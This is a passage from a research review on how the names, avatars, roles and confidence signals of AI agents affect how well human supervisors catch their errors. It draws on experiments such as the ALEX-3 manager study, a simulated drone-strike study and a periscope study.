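| F1 | 0.44 | −0.069 | +0.015 |
| Recall | 0.37 | −0.071 | +0.015 |
| Precision | 0.70 | −0.077 | −0.012 |
| Asked for a second review despite the stakes | 50% | +22 points | −3 points |
| Accountability assigned to self | 51 of 100 | −9 | +1 |
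| Accountability assigned to the AI system | 19 of 100 | +8 | +2 |

Out of 100 planted errors, managers in these companies would catch about 37 if they thought a tool had drafted the documents and about 30 if they thought ALEX-3 had. Precision also appears to have fallen, although that estimate is less certain. Leniency would tend to raise precision, because lenient managers object only in clear cases, so a fall in both precision and the share of errors caught looks more like careless reading.

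The evidence is weaker for the two accountability rows than for escalation and F1. The gap between the two kinds of company is 2.9 standard errors for escalation and 2.2 for F1, but only 1.9 and 1.8 for the accountability measures, which fall short of the usual 5% threshold. Even with ALEX-3 as the author, managers in these companies assigned themselves the largest share of accountability, about 42 points.

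The AI employee label didn't detectably change how confident managers were in signing off the documents. A company that surveyed its supervisors about their confidence would therefore not have learned that they were catching fewer errors.

### Passing the buck, or asking for help

Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that the extra requests for review were people "passing the buck" and making work for a colleague. Wiles interpreted them similarly, telling HRD that managers who hand the work on feel it already isn't their job.

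Under the experiment's rules, though, requesting a review was usually the right decision, because most managers caught fewer than half of the errors and so stood to gain tickets by asking for one. The researchers also recorded whether each manager's decision matched their performance. In companies with agents on their charts, the AI employee label raised the share of matching decisions by about 17 percentage points, from roughly 51%.

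The extra requests were mostly justified, but this may have been luck rather than managers knowing they had missed things. When most people have done badly, any increase in requests will produce more matching decisions, even if people ask at random. A second version of the measure, based on managers' own assessment of their performance, hardly changed.

Nobody carried out the second reviews, so their effect is unknown. With a fresh and careful second reviewer, more of ALEX-3's errors than the tool's might be caught in the end, though the review would take extra time. But if the second reviewer assumes that the manager has already checked the document, the errors will remain even though two people have approved it.

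### Why accounts of the study give different numbers

Accounts differ on whether managers caught 16% or 18% fewer errors. The 16% is the fall in F1 (0.069 divided by 0.44). The 18% appears in a summary of *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard Business Review article for executives, and is probably the fall in recall. A drop of 0.071 is 19% of the subgroup's raw average of 0.37 and 18% of the baseline implied by the regression (0.393). "Fewer errors" also describes recall better than F1, which depends on false alarms as well. The researchers have not confirmed this interpretation.

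A more serious difference is that some accounts don't mention that the effect was confined to managers in companies with agents on their charts. Krass, HRD and the abstract in MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *IDE Lunch Seminar with Emma Wiles* (2026) all make this clear. O’Donnell's (2026) MIT Technology Review article, *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*, gives the 18% fall and a 44% rise in escalation as if they applied to all the managers in the study, and the summary of Kropp and colleagues' article does the same with the 18%. The 44% is a relative increase, from 50% to about 72%.

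The detailed numbers come from a March 2026 draft that Wiles and colleagues marked as preliminary. HRD describes a July version with a new subtitle, "Evidence on Delegation and Oversight", but the same 16% fall in the same subgroup.

Another public summary by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues lists further harms from the randomised experiment, including that humanising AI can "erode professional identity and trust". In the March draft, the evidence for this is correlations from the survey. Managers whose leaders called AI a teammate were more worried about their jobs and trusted their company less to use AI well, but they were also more optimistic and keener to adopt it. Companies that use the word "teammate" also differ from others in many ways, which could explain these correlations. When the researchers assigned the label at random, it had no detectable effect on worries about job security.

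It had no detectable effect on willingness to adopt AI tools either, which matters because leaders often choose humanlike labels to encourage adoption. But the test was weak, because about 90% of the managers in the AI tool group already wanted to adopt AI, which left little room for a label to increase that share.

### How far to trust the subgroup result

Researchers who divide a sample in enough ways will eventually find a subgroup with a striking effect, so it matters whether they chose the division in advance. The public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), dates from January 2026, just before the experiment. It lists the three descriptions of the author and the main outcomes, but it does not mention companies with agents on their organizational charts or list accountability as an outcome. The full analysis plan isn't public and may include both. Until the researchers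 release it, it is safest to treat the subgroup result as a promising hypothesis.

Some evidence supports the subgroup result. Managers answered the question about charts before the researchers showed them any label, so the label can't have influenced who was in the subgroup. Wiles and colleagues also split the sample by daily AI use, company size and whether the company was in technology, and none of these splits produced the same pattern. They don't report a split by seniority, although 43% of the respondents in companies with agents on their charts were middle managers, against 30% elsewhere. If middle managers react more strongly to the idea of an AI employee, the chart may explain little of the pattern. The subgroup is also small. If 23% of those who finished belonged to it, only about 60 of its managers saw each description.

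A larger problem is the wording. The AI tool and AI employee descriptions differ in at least five respects:

| | AI tool | AI employee |
|---|---|---|
| Who produced the draft | The manager, using the tool | ALEX-3 |
| Name | None | ALEX-3 |
| Time in use | Only recently | Six months |
| Relationship | A tool the manager uses | A direct report |
| Place on the organisational chart | Not mentioned | Listed |

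Any of these could have produced the effect. The difference in authorship seems especially important, because people presumably check their own work differently from work they are given to review, and a manager who "used" a tool is the author of the result while one who supervises ALEX-3 is its reviewer. A designer could make the supervisor more of an author without changing the agent's name, for instance by having the supervisor start each run of "Invoice matching" instead of receiving its finished drafts.

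Some of the reduced checking could also be a reasonable response to ALEX-3's implied track record, since it makes sense to check a new tool more closely than an agent that has worked on the team for six months without being removed. That doesn't explain the extra escalation very well, because managers who trusted ALEX-3's record should have wanted fewer second reviews.

The human employee group was meant to show whether managers respond this way to any employee or only to an artificial one. Wiles and colleagues conclude that managers treat AI employees as a separate category, neither tool nor human subordinate. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), a report of field experiments on teamwork, argues that people can hand work to an AI partner with fewer social consequences because they have no relationship with it to protect, which may be one reason for the distinction. Krass and HRD go further,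 reporting that managers were most careful with the human's work.

The March draft gives only weak support for that last claim. Across all managers, F1 was practically the same for the human's documents as for the tool's. The human label's effect on escalation in companies with agents on their charts is close to zero in the written results, but the graph beside them shows a fall of almost 14 points (−0.137).

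The two numbers come from different regressions. The regression behind the text assumes that the human label has the same effect in every company, and gives −0.009. The regression behind the graph allows that effect to vary, but assumes that the AI employee label has the same effect everywhere. The many requests for review of ALEX-3's work therefore raise the apparent baseline for companies with agents on their charts, which makes the human's figure look low. A rough reconstruction from the published coefficients, assuming equal group sizes, suggests a true fall of around 5 points, which could easily be chance. The same method reduces the fall in F1 for ALEX-3 from about 7 points to about 6.

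The researchers also present a formal comparison with the human employee as the baseline. It yields the same subgroup estimate for F1 (−0.084, standard error 0.039) because it is the same regression with a different reference group, so it adds no independent evidence. A regression that let both labels' effects vary by company would be more informative, and the researchers already have the data for it.

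### Whether people take more of the blame when their partner is an AI

Other experiments seem to point the opposite way on responsibility. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 people from an online panel. In a typical study, participants imagined working in a bank team that approved loans, alongside either a human colleague or an AI system. They then learned that an internal audit had found their team responsible for discriminatory lending, with no indication of which member was at fault. They used a slider from 0 to 100 to divide responsibility between themselves and their partner.

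People assigned themselves more responsibility when their partner was an AI. In the initial study, they took 48 points with an AI partner and 41 with a human one. The gap was 9 to 14 points in the later studies (Nyilasy and colleagues give two slightly different values for the largest). It appeared whether participants judged themselves or another person, and for both a minor filing error and falsified financial information.

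Nyilasy and colleagues think the reason is perceived autonomy. People see an AI system as bound by its instructions, so they assume the human had the real choice. In the study that measured this, autonomy ratings accounted for about 5 points of the 12-point average effect. How much of a mind people attributed to the partner did not explain the gap. This is some evidence that a more lifelike agent does not automatically draw more blame, although the researchers measured both perceptions rather than varying them.

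These studies were not preregistered, and every scenario involved bank loans. Participants didn't check any work, so the results don't show whether people who accept more responsibility also catch more errors.

The two lines of research mostly don't contradict each other, because they make different comparisons. Wiles and colleagues mainly compare an AI employee with an AI tool, while Nyilasy and colleagues compare an AI partner with a human partner. People could well blame an AI employee more than a tool but less than a human colleague.

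The experiment with ALEX-3 allows a closer comparison because it included a human employee. Across all managers, those who reviewed ALEX-3's work assigned themselves about 2 points more accountability than those who reviewed the human Alex's work. Nyilasy and colleagues would predict a difference in this direction, but it is tiny. In companies with agents on their charts, managers instead assigned themselves about 6 points less accountability with ALEX-3 than with the human.

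Perceived autonomy might explain the reversal. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that their effect could reverse when people believe an AI has broad delegated authority, and putting an AI on the organisational chart may give them that impression. Wiles and colleagues didn't measure perceived autonomy, so this is speculation. The response formats also differed, because participants in the loan studies had to choose between two parties, whereas the managers could also assign points to their team and to the leadership. The managers gave the team about 12 more points with a human employee than with an AI tool, presumably because the human employee, Alex, belonged to the team.

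The loan studies also raise a practical worry: if observers already tend to hold the human responsible, a supervisor may be blamed for an error they had little chance of catching. Wiles mainly recommends that a person own every agent and answer for what it does wrong. This is sensible, and how to display that owner is a matter for the agent's identity record. But naming an owner only decides in advance whom to blame unless that person also has enough time to check the agent's work and the authority to stop it.

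### Personal, product and functional names

Two sources of advice for employers describe AI agents differently but recommend similar oversight. The consultancy Digital Adaption (2026) tells companies to say "the invoice matching workflow" instead of "Ingrid", while Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, recommends treating agents less like new technology and more like employees. For Fuller, this means defined roles, clear boundaries, explicit accountability and regular evaluation, all of which a process called "Invoice matching" can have. Digital Adaption also wants a named human owner and a month of checks on the output before the company gives the agent more to do. Neither source bases its advice on an experiment with names.

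A designer has roughly three kinds of name to choose from:

- A personal name, such as Alex or Ingrid, is easy to remember and to use in conversation. But it tells the supervisor nothing about the agent's work, and in a shared log "approved by Alex" could refer to a colleague.
- A product name is the vendor's name for the system. It helps when someone has to report a fault to the vendor, but one product may run a dozen agents with different permissions in the same company.
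- A functional name, such as "Invoice matching", tells the supervisor what the agent is for. It can go out of date when the agent takes on new tasks, and it may suggest the reliability of ordinary software.

The name ALEX-3 falls between a personal name and a product name. Experiments so far have tested only a few of the possible contrasts.

| Contrast | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed AI tool against ALEX-3 as a direct report on the chart (Wiles and colleagues) | Errors caught and escalation | No average effect; fewer errors caught and more escalation in companies with agents on their charts |
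| ALEX-3 against a human Alex in the same role (Wiles and colleagues) | Errors caught and escalation | No detectable average difference |
| AI partner against human partner (Nyilasy and colleagues) | Responsibility for an imagined error | More responsibility placed on the human when the partner is an AI |
| "bot#156" against "David" (the investment chatbot study by Reani and colleagues) | How human the chatbot seemed, and trust in it | Almost no difference |

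None of these experiments compares a functional name with a personal one while keeping the role the same, and none isolates the word "teammate" or "assistant". The survey combined "teammate" and "employee" in a single figure. Only the chatbot study varied a name by itself, and its result suggests that a name alone does little. If so, the loss of accuracy with ALEX-3 came from the role, the authorship or the place on the chart.

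If so, changing "Alex" to "Invoice matching" might not improve checking much while the organization chart still shows the agent as a direct report and its drafts arrive finished. A designer who wants to act on the present evidence should probably start with the role, and describe the agent as something the supervisor uses and is accountable for. The functional name is still the better default because it takes no extra work and tells a new supervisor what the agent does, but it hasn't been tested as a way to catch more errors.

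## Choosing the agent's appearance: face, character or plain symbol

An agent usually has a picture beside its name, if only to help the supervisor find it in a list. For an agent called "Invoice matching", the picture could be a photograph of a smiling accountant, a cartoon animal, a small robot or a grey document with a tick. Before anything goes wrong, the picture may influence what the supervisor expects of the agent, and therefore how much access they give it and which outputs they check. After an error, the picture may influence how quickly they lose confidence in the agent.

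### Jolly and the Dots

Two heavily publicised consumer agents of 2026 appear as cartoon characters. Meta's Muse, released in September, sends email, shops and books travel for people. De and Maddox's *AI agents with friendly faces and adorable bodies can distract you* compares its default character, Jolly, to a digitised teddy bear that blinks and waves. Three weeks later OpenAI introduced Dots, agents that keep working in the background on goals the user sets. According to *'Peludos' e 'fofinhos'* (2026), in the Brazilian business publication Exame, they look like plump, rainbow-coloured bubbles in sunglasses and berets.

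An agent's appearance and its role label can give conflicting impressions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said people could delegate to a Dot as they would to "a high agency engineer or a chief of staff", according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Few people would infer either role from a Dot that looks like a bubble in a beret.

Users of Meta's Muse can name the agent, create an avatar for it and adjust how it communicates, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). The avatar can resemble a person, an animal or something else, and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, demonstrated one that was a fluffy white dog, according to Perez's *Meta says US users can now video chat with their Muse AI*. So the designer may not decide what the agent looks like, and two people with the same agent may form quite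 different impressions of it.

The people who use these agents also supervise them. Meta promises in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that Muse will check with the user before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and that users can see a complete audit trail of what it has done and plans to do. Dots users can set rules for when an agent may act alone, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches Autonomous AI Dots Agents For ChatGPT Users*. A product can evidently have both a cartoon character and a proper record of actions. OpenAI is also testing specialist Dots internally on work that includes invoice processing. Accounts clerks may soon be reviewing payments drafted by a bubble-shaped character if OpenAI gives these agents the same faces.

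Meta's stated reason for the character has little to do with supervision. According to Báo Mới's *Đằng sau chiến lược 'đáng yêu hóa' trợ lý AI Muse*, a Vietnamese summary of English-language reporting, Meta product executive Mona Sarantakos said the team wanted people to feel at ease, not as if they were talking to a logo or a company. That may be a good reason for a consumer product, but it doesn't suggest that users will notice a wrong booking.

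### Infant-like features

Cute characters often have the proportions of infants. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz argued in the 1940s that a large head, round cheeks, big eyes and a plump body prompt adults to care for a baby, and that people respond the same way to animals and dolls with those features. Jolly has the round body and pink cheeks, though its eyes are small. According to Báo Mới, Julian De Freitas, a marketing researcher at Harvard, told reporters that cute features can make a product seem warmer and less frightening, which matters if people are to hand over personal tasks to it.

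De and Maddox argue that cuteness is dangerous because it softens how people perceive risks such as data collection and distracts them into letting agents act without clear consent. Unlike a Tamagotchi, the digital pet of the 1990s, an agent with a similar face can read its owner's messages or spend their money. In *Meta's new AI avatar is making me feel infantilised*, the design journalist Fear found Jolly endearing but suspected that it was meant to make the technology look less threatening than it is.

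The argument is most convincing about permissions, because people decide how much access to grant at the start, when they know little about an agent except how it looks. It is weaker about checking the agent's work, because De and Maddox study how companies present technology and don't report an experiment that counts missed errors. Childlike features could even make supervisors check more carefully, since most people watch young children more closely than adults. A supervisor who sees the agent as a clumsy little creature might forgive its errors but might also expect to find more of them.

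### What a human face, a robot and a symbol suggest

Researchers in Switzerland and elsewhere compared three forms of an AI agent by having white-collar workers put on headsets and work with it in a virtual office. The agent was either a text display that answered in at most 25 words, a talking desk robot, or a life-sized figure with a human face and clothes, named Johan or Johanna. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Humanlike AI in the workplace* (2025) summarises the results, which come largely from interviews.

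People described Johanna as a colleague and the desk robot as a tool. They greeted Johanna, turned towards her and said please and thank you, while most of those with the robot stared at the screen and gave commands. One participant gave the robot short, simple answers, thinking that machines need precise instructions, but felt able to talk to Johanna like a colleague and expected her to work out what they meant. This expectation is risky when people delegate work to an agent. An experienced clerk would understand "Pay the usual suppliers", but an agent may pay a supplier the company dropped in March.

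When Johan or Johanna misunderstood an instruction, participants tended to be forgiving. But some found the figure unsettling, and people were disappointed when such a lifelike agent was slow or inaccurate. The researchers asked participants about their feelings and didn't count the errors participants caught. The three agents also differed in voice and in how much they could say, so the face may not explain all the differences in participants' reactions.

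A human portrait implies things that are false of an agent, such as an age and a sex. A robot image avoids most of this and shows that a machine did the work. But it may suggest mechanical consistency, which language models don't have, and it doesn't show which machine did what. An abstract symbol suggests very little until someone learns what it stands for. This is mostly an advantage on an oversight screen, because a designer can give the "Invoice matching" agent a document icon and use colour to mark the drafts that need attention.

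Designers also need to decide what a moving face's expressions mean. Perez reports that Muse's avatar uses "subtle expressions and gestures" that match the tone of the conversation. An agent that cheerfully reports a wrong payment would presumably look cheerful too. In a 2022 driving experiment, the agents instead had a different expression for each system state (waiting, listening, talking and loading), which at least gave the driver accurate information.

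### Advisers whose reliability declines

The experiments closest to the supervisor's problem are the three in *Almost Human*, by Ewart de Visser and colleagues (2016). People tried to predict the next number in a pattern with advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. The researchers wanted to know whether people would lose trust at the same rate in each case.

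Trust fell more slowly when the adviser was more humanlike, and this effect was larger when people were more uncertain. But when the advisers also tried to repair trust in a humanlike way, for example by apologising, the differences between them largely disappeared. An adviser's words after an error may therefore preserve trust about as much as its face does, so a designer who replaces Alex's portrait with an icon but leaves in "Sorry about that, I'll be more careful" may have changed people's trust very little.

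De Visser and colleagues treat resilient trust as something designers can use. But the adviser in their task really was getting worse, and people who kept trusting it were making a mistake. The experiment also predates language-model agents, and its participants had no document to check the advice against, whereas an accounts clerk can open the purchase order. It is good evidence that humanlike presentation can slow the loss of trust, but it doesn't show how many errors a supervisor would miss with the evidence at hand.

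### Robot advice in simulated drone strikes

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond to advice that was worthless by design. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight greyscale images for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, they could change their answer, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded participants that errors could kill children.

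The robot disagreed with participants at random in half the trials. It had told them that it could make mistakes, and nobody learned during the task who was right. In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed 58.3% of their judgments when the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 people online, they reversed 67.3%. When the robot agreed, they almost never changed their answer.

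Those percentages mix right and wrong first judgments. For the first experiment, the published averages make it possible to separate them:

1. First judgments were right in 72.1% of trials. After the robot disagreed, final judgments were right in only 53.8%, a net loss of 18.3 points.
2. Each reversal turns a right answer into a wrong one or the other way round. The two kinds together make up 58.3% of the disagreement trials, and they differ by 18.3 points.
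3. So people went from right to wrong in 38.3% of those trials and from wrong to right in 20.0%.
4. Dividing by the share of first judgments that were right (72.1%) and wrong (27.9%) gives reversal rates of about 53% and 72%.

People gave up roughly half of their correct judgments because a robot disagreed at random. This estimate assumes that first judgments were equally accurate whether or not the robot then disagreed, which is reasonable because the disagreement was random. The same calculation for the second experiment suggests that people reversed 70% of their correct judgments and 62% of their wrong ones. That conflicts with the researchers' finding that people were less likely to reverse a correct judgment, so the 70% is not reliable.

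Appearance made much less difference than the disagreement itself. In the first experiment, half the participants faced a life-sized humanoid robot and half saw it projected on a screen. People rated the physical robot as slightly more intelligent but didn't follow it more. The second experiment compared three robots on a screen.

| Robot | Behaviour during the task | Judgments reversed when it disagreed |
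|---|---|---|
| Humanoid with a face | Spoke, gestured and changed expression | 67.9% |
| Plain machine with a camera | Spoke the same lines | 68.9% |
| The same plain machine | Showed its answer in a text box | 65.1% |

Any effect came from the robots' speech, and the humanoid's face and body added nothing to it. Holbrook and colleagues report a modest, statistically significant effect for both talking robots, but their tests compare people's responses to disagreement with their responses to agreement. For disagreements alone, the coefficients that seem to match the gaps in the table are not statistically significant (p = 0.33 for the humanoid and 0.24 for the talking machine).

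People reversed about two-thirds of their judgments even for a text box, so a plain design may not make them more sceptical. They tended to follow a robot more if they thought it was intelligent, and on average they rated the robots as better at the task than themselves. They rated the three robots as similarly intelligent despite their different appearances. Showing people an accurate record of the agent's past performance would probably do more to correct these impressions than using a less friendly picture.

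The task differs from oversight because participants were unsure of a memory and could not check it. Deferring to a second opinion was therefore understandable, since they did not know it was random. They were also least confident about the judgments they reversed. A supervisor who can compare an invoice with an order is in a much better position, provided they open both documents.

### Characters on a car's dashboard

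*Driving With Agents* (Cheng, Meng and colleagues, 2022) studied people who had another job to do while an agent talked to them. It put 116 licensed drivers, with an average age of about 23, in a driving simulator with a voice assistant. The assistant had either just a head or a full body with arms and legs, and it appeared either on a tablet or as a physical figure on the dashboard.

Neither feature had an overall effect on trust, how much in control the drivers felt or how well they drove, but the two features interacted. Drivers who had the full-bodied agent as a physical figure trusted it less than those who saw it on the tablet, apparently because they felt less in control. Cheng and colleagues had suspected that a strong sense of another person in the car might have this effect. Drivers unfamiliar with such systems found the more humanlike agent more credible.

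This is weak evidence about portraits on an oversight screen. Even the less humanlike agent had a head and facial expressions, so no group drove with a plain symbol, and the drivers weren't looking for the agent's mistakes. The interaction is also one of several that the researchers tested without a firm prediction. Still, it counts against the idea that every extra human feature adds trust. The result for unfamiliar users is worth testing in supervisors, since a new clerk who doesn't know the agent's record has little besides its appearance to judge it by.

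### Faces change attitudes more than behaviour

Single experiments on appearance are mostly small, so the combined results deserve more weight. Yee, Bailenson and Rickertsen (2007) compared interfaces with and without a humanlike face in a meta-analysis of 25 studies. Adding a face explained only two or three per cent of the variation in results, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.15. As a rough illustration, about 57% of users who see a face would score above the overall median, compared with about 43% of those who don't.

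Giving an interface a face had a larger effect on people's answers in questionnaires and interviews than on their behavior, such as task performance or memory for material. Making the face behave more realistically mattered less than having one at all. The interfaces dated from the 1990s and early 2000s, and a face that moves and answers in real time might have more effect. Still, a company that surveyed its supervisors about a new portrait would be measuring the kind of outcome that portraits change most.

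Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch (2021) did the same for robots, with 78 studies and around 6,000 participants. Humanlike design had a medium-sized positive effect overall, clearly larger than in the earlier analysis. However, most of the studies measured how people perceived the robot, and the researchers found no positive effect on task performance. The benefits were most consistent for social robots. A face may well help a receptionist robot, but an invoice agent has no similar social role.

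Some individual studies show the same gap. Cheng and colleagues cite an experiment by Kulms and Kopp in which people reported more trust in a more humanlike agent but took no more of its advice. An experiment with a simulated submarine task found no effect from adding an avatar.

The evidence on current AI agents is thinner. The photograph in the investment chatbot study by Reani and colleagues didn't detectably change trust, the Swiss study relied mostly on interviews, and the experiment with ALEX-3 varied the agent's name and role instead of its face. An experiment could give supervisors the same drafts with the same planted errors, showing some a portrait of the agent and others an icon. This would be simple to run and would answer the question much more directly than any of these studies.

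### When trust should survive an error

De Visser's result matters most for an agent whose quality changes. Suppose the invoice agent's accuracy falls steadily from 95% to 70% over a hundred drafts, perhaps because a large supplier has gradually moved its customers to a new invoice layout that the agent misreads. About 17 or 18 of the hundred drafts would then be wrong.

One supervisor checks every fifth draft throughout and catches every error in the drafts they check. They find three or four errors, and about 14 wrong drafts go through. If the agent had stayed at 95% accuracy, only 4 would have gone through. The decline is hard to notice from the checks alone, because the first ten turn up about one error on average and the last ten only two or three.

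A second supervisor starts the same way but checks every draft after finding a second error. The table gives the expected averages over many runs of a hundred drafts.

| | Agent stays at 95% | Agent falls from 95% to 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 5 | 17.5 |
| Missed if the supervisor keeps checking one in five | 4 | 13.9 |
| Missed if the supervisor checks everything after the second error | 3.6 | 7.2 |
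| Extra checks the second supervisor makes | 7.5 | 28 |

With the steady agent, the second supervisor's alarm mostly wastes effort. About a quarter of the time, two errors occur by chance and trigger a full check, and catching each additional error takes about 20 extra checks. It is therefore useful to keep trusting this agent after a couple of errors. With the failing agent, catching each additional error takes only about 4 extra checks, and the alarm halves the number of wrong drafts that get through.

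If a friendly portrait keeps the supervisor checking one draft in five when they would otherwise have reacted by checking more, it saves seven or eight checks with a good agent but lets through nearly seven more wrong drafts with a failing one. Which matters more depends on how much work a check takes and how much harm a wrong payment does. For invoices, the missed errors seem to matter more, since a check takes minutes and recovering money from the wrong supplier can take weeks. An agent that suggests restaurants could reasonably have the friendlier face.

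Real supervisors would do worse than either of these. Managers in the ALEX-3 experiment who thought they were reviewing a tool's work caught 41% of the planted errors. At that rate, someone who checked every fifth draft would find only one or two of the 17 or 18 errors and might never reach the point of alarm, so preserving their trust is not the priority.

A running count of errors would help more with an agent whose work is getting worse if it showed recent results separately. It could read "3 errors found in the last 10 checks, 1 in the 10 before that", and the interface could send a larger share of drafts for checking when the number rises. A company that wants to keep its cartoon character could tie the character's expression to the same count, but the number should still be visible beside it. For a new oversight screen, a plain icon that shows the agent's function is the better default,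 because there is no good evidence that a face helps supervisors find errors and some weak evidence that it causes them to miss errors.

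## Showing when the agent is likely to be wrong: voice, wording and confidence displays

A running count of errors helps a supervisor judge an agent over several weeks, but it doesn't show which draft in today's batch is wrong. For that, the interface needs a confidence display, which is any spoken, written or graphic signal of how likely an output is to be right. It could be a hesitant voice, the words "I'm not sure" or a score of 62%. Whatever its form, a signal of doubt doesn't help much unless it appears mainly on outputs that are wrong.

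### An adviser with an uncertain voice

Carter, Loft and Visser (2023), in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, varied how humanlike a signal was separately from the information it carried. They recruited 98 students at the University of Western Australia for an online periscope simulator and analysed data from 93, excluding three who failed attention checks and two who took more than two hours. Each student judged whether the ships in 96 pictures were warships or merchant ships, and which of eight directions each was heading in. An automated adviser called SAM answered first, and the student accepted its answer or entered a different one, then got feedback. SAM was right about 48 of the 96 ships.

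Some students saw SAM as a humanoid robot (the avatar) and others saw only a camera eye. SAM also had one of three voices, which the researchers made from recordings of the same man:

- The flat voice had no inflection.
- The random voice gave one fact (the ship's type or its heading) in a confident falling tone and the other in a questioning rising tone, regardless of which was right.
- The informative voice used the rising tone only for a fact that was wrong.

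| Version of SAM | d′ | Trust questionnaire | Confidence in accepted advice (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat voice | 2.06 | 4.55 | 4.99 |
| Random voice | 2.16 | 4.90 | 4.97 |
| Informative voice | 4.54 | 5.39 | 5.79 |
| Avatar | 3.06 | 4.93 | 5.36 |
| Camera eye | 2.87 | 4.93 | 5.17 |

The d′ scores measure how well students told SAM's right answers from its wrong ones. A student equally inclined to accept or reject answers would accept about 7 of the 48 wrong answers at the flat voice's score, but fewer than one at the informative voice's score. The scores for the avatar and the eye each correspond to accepting 3 or 4 wrong answers, and the statistical analysis favoured no difference between the two.

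The random voice is the most useful comparison because it tests whether humanlike intonation helps by itself. Students rated it as clearly more humanlike than the flat voice and not clearly different from the informative voice, but it was no better than the flat voice at helping them catch errors.

The trust questionnaire would have been a poor guide to how well students spotted SAM's mistakes. Students trusted the informative voice more than the flat one, but there was negligible evidence that they trusted it more than the random one. The paper's abstract nevertheless calls the informative voice's advantage on the trust measures decisive. Among students who heard the random voice, trust in SAM had no correlation with their ability to spot its mistakes, as measured by d′ (r = −0.001).

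### Trust as the ability to predict failures

Carter and colleagues explain the result with their Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model. It defines trust in an unusual way, as a person's confidence that they can predict when the automation will fail. In the model, this confidence develops in a loop:

1. Experience gives the supervisor some understanding of when the agent works well.
2. The supervisor uses that understanding to predict how the agent will do on the next case.
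3. If the prediction turns out right, the supervisor's confidence in it grows, even when the prediction was that the agent would fail. A surprise reduces confidence.
4. The supervisor revises the understanding and tries again.

On this account, a humanlike cue improves the supervisor's judgement only if it conveys information about the case at hand that helps to predict failures. A friendly face might raise trust at first, but the effect should fade with experience. The model also predicts that supervisors can suddenly lose trust in an agent that makes very few errors if they don't expect those errors. According to Lucas and colleagues, people who have no evidence about a machine tend to assume that it is perfect, which would make this loss of trust worse.

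The model predicts that students will improve with practice only when the voice is informative. In the informative-voice group, d′ rose from 3.16 over the first 16 ships to 3.85 over the last 16, while in the random-voice group it hardly changed. But d′ also rose in the flat-voice group, from 1.63 to 2.13. The evidence for that rise was inconclusive, but the rise was not much smaller than the informative-voice group's, so the results support the prediction only modestly.

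A voice that points out every error ought to help under almost any theory of trust, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer this model over others. It is better evidence that information matters more than a humanlike manner.

SAM's errors also followed a rule that can be worked out from the published reliability figures. SAM was always right in clear weather, always wrong in fog and right half the time in haze. It was right for 67% of near ships and 33% of distant ones. These figures are consistent only if, in haze, SAM got every near ship right and every distant ship wrong. A student who spotted this pattern could have scored perfectly even with the flat voice.

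The researchers had told all the students that SAM struggled in haze and fog, especially at long range, and the students had 96 rounds of feedback to learn the rest from. Those with the flat or random voice still fell far short on average. This suggests that an oversight interface should mark each scanned invoice as it comes up, because telling the accounts clerk during training that the invoice agent is bad with scanned documents isn't enough.

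### What the periscope experiment leaves open

The informative voice marked every error and never marked a right answer, which no real agent could do. An agent that could detect all its own errors could hold those drafts back instead. The gap between 4.54 and 2.06 is therefore an upper limit on what this kind of cue might achieve, and an imperfect cue would achieve less.

The groups' training also differed. Only students with the informative voice learned that the inflections had a meaning, and they practised until they could tell the two tones apart. A fair trial of the cue required this training, so the result applies to people who know what the signal means. A new supervisor who hears a rising tone or sees an amber dot without explanation might ignore it.

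The result for the avatar is weaker than it looks. Students who saw only one version of SAM rated the avatar no more humanlike than the eye (1.46 against 1.56). The abstract's claim that people found the avatar more humanlike comes from a follow-up with 17 other people who saw both pictures. So the avatar may not have made SAM seem noticeably more human to participants in the main experiment, and both versions had a man's name and voice. The result agrees with the meta-analyses of faces but adds little to them.

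Finally, no group saw a percentage, a warning icon or a line of text instead of hearing the voice. SAM's answers appeared on the screen as symbols while it spoke, so the researchers could have compared the voice with colouring the doubtful answer amber. Without that comparison, the study gives no reason to prefer a human voice to a plain symbol with the same information. The researchers' own model predicts that either would work. A voice is useful to someone whose eyes are busy, such as a driver, but an accounts clerk is already looking at the draft and would see a symbol there.

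Carter and colleagues see the same principle in a driving study. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) had people use a highly automated car in a simulator while doing other tasks. For some drivers, a cartoon figure shrugged when the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, these drivers had more time left before a collision than drivers without the warning. They were also more aware that the car could fail, and they trusted it more.

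The humanlike shrug did some good, but this doesn't show that oversight screens need characters, because the drivers without the character had no uncertainty signal. An orange light might have given them the same extra time. Carter and colleagues attribute the benefit to the information rather than the figure's human appearance.

### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

Most agents communicate in text, where the closest equivalent of a rising tone is a hedge. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, compared first-person hedges with impersonal ones. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and showed most participants answers from a fictional AI search engine. Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had generated the answers in July 2023, so the study is dated, but its design is still instructive. Four of the eight answers were right. For some participants, half the answers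 began with words such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for others, with words such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Some first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Some impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

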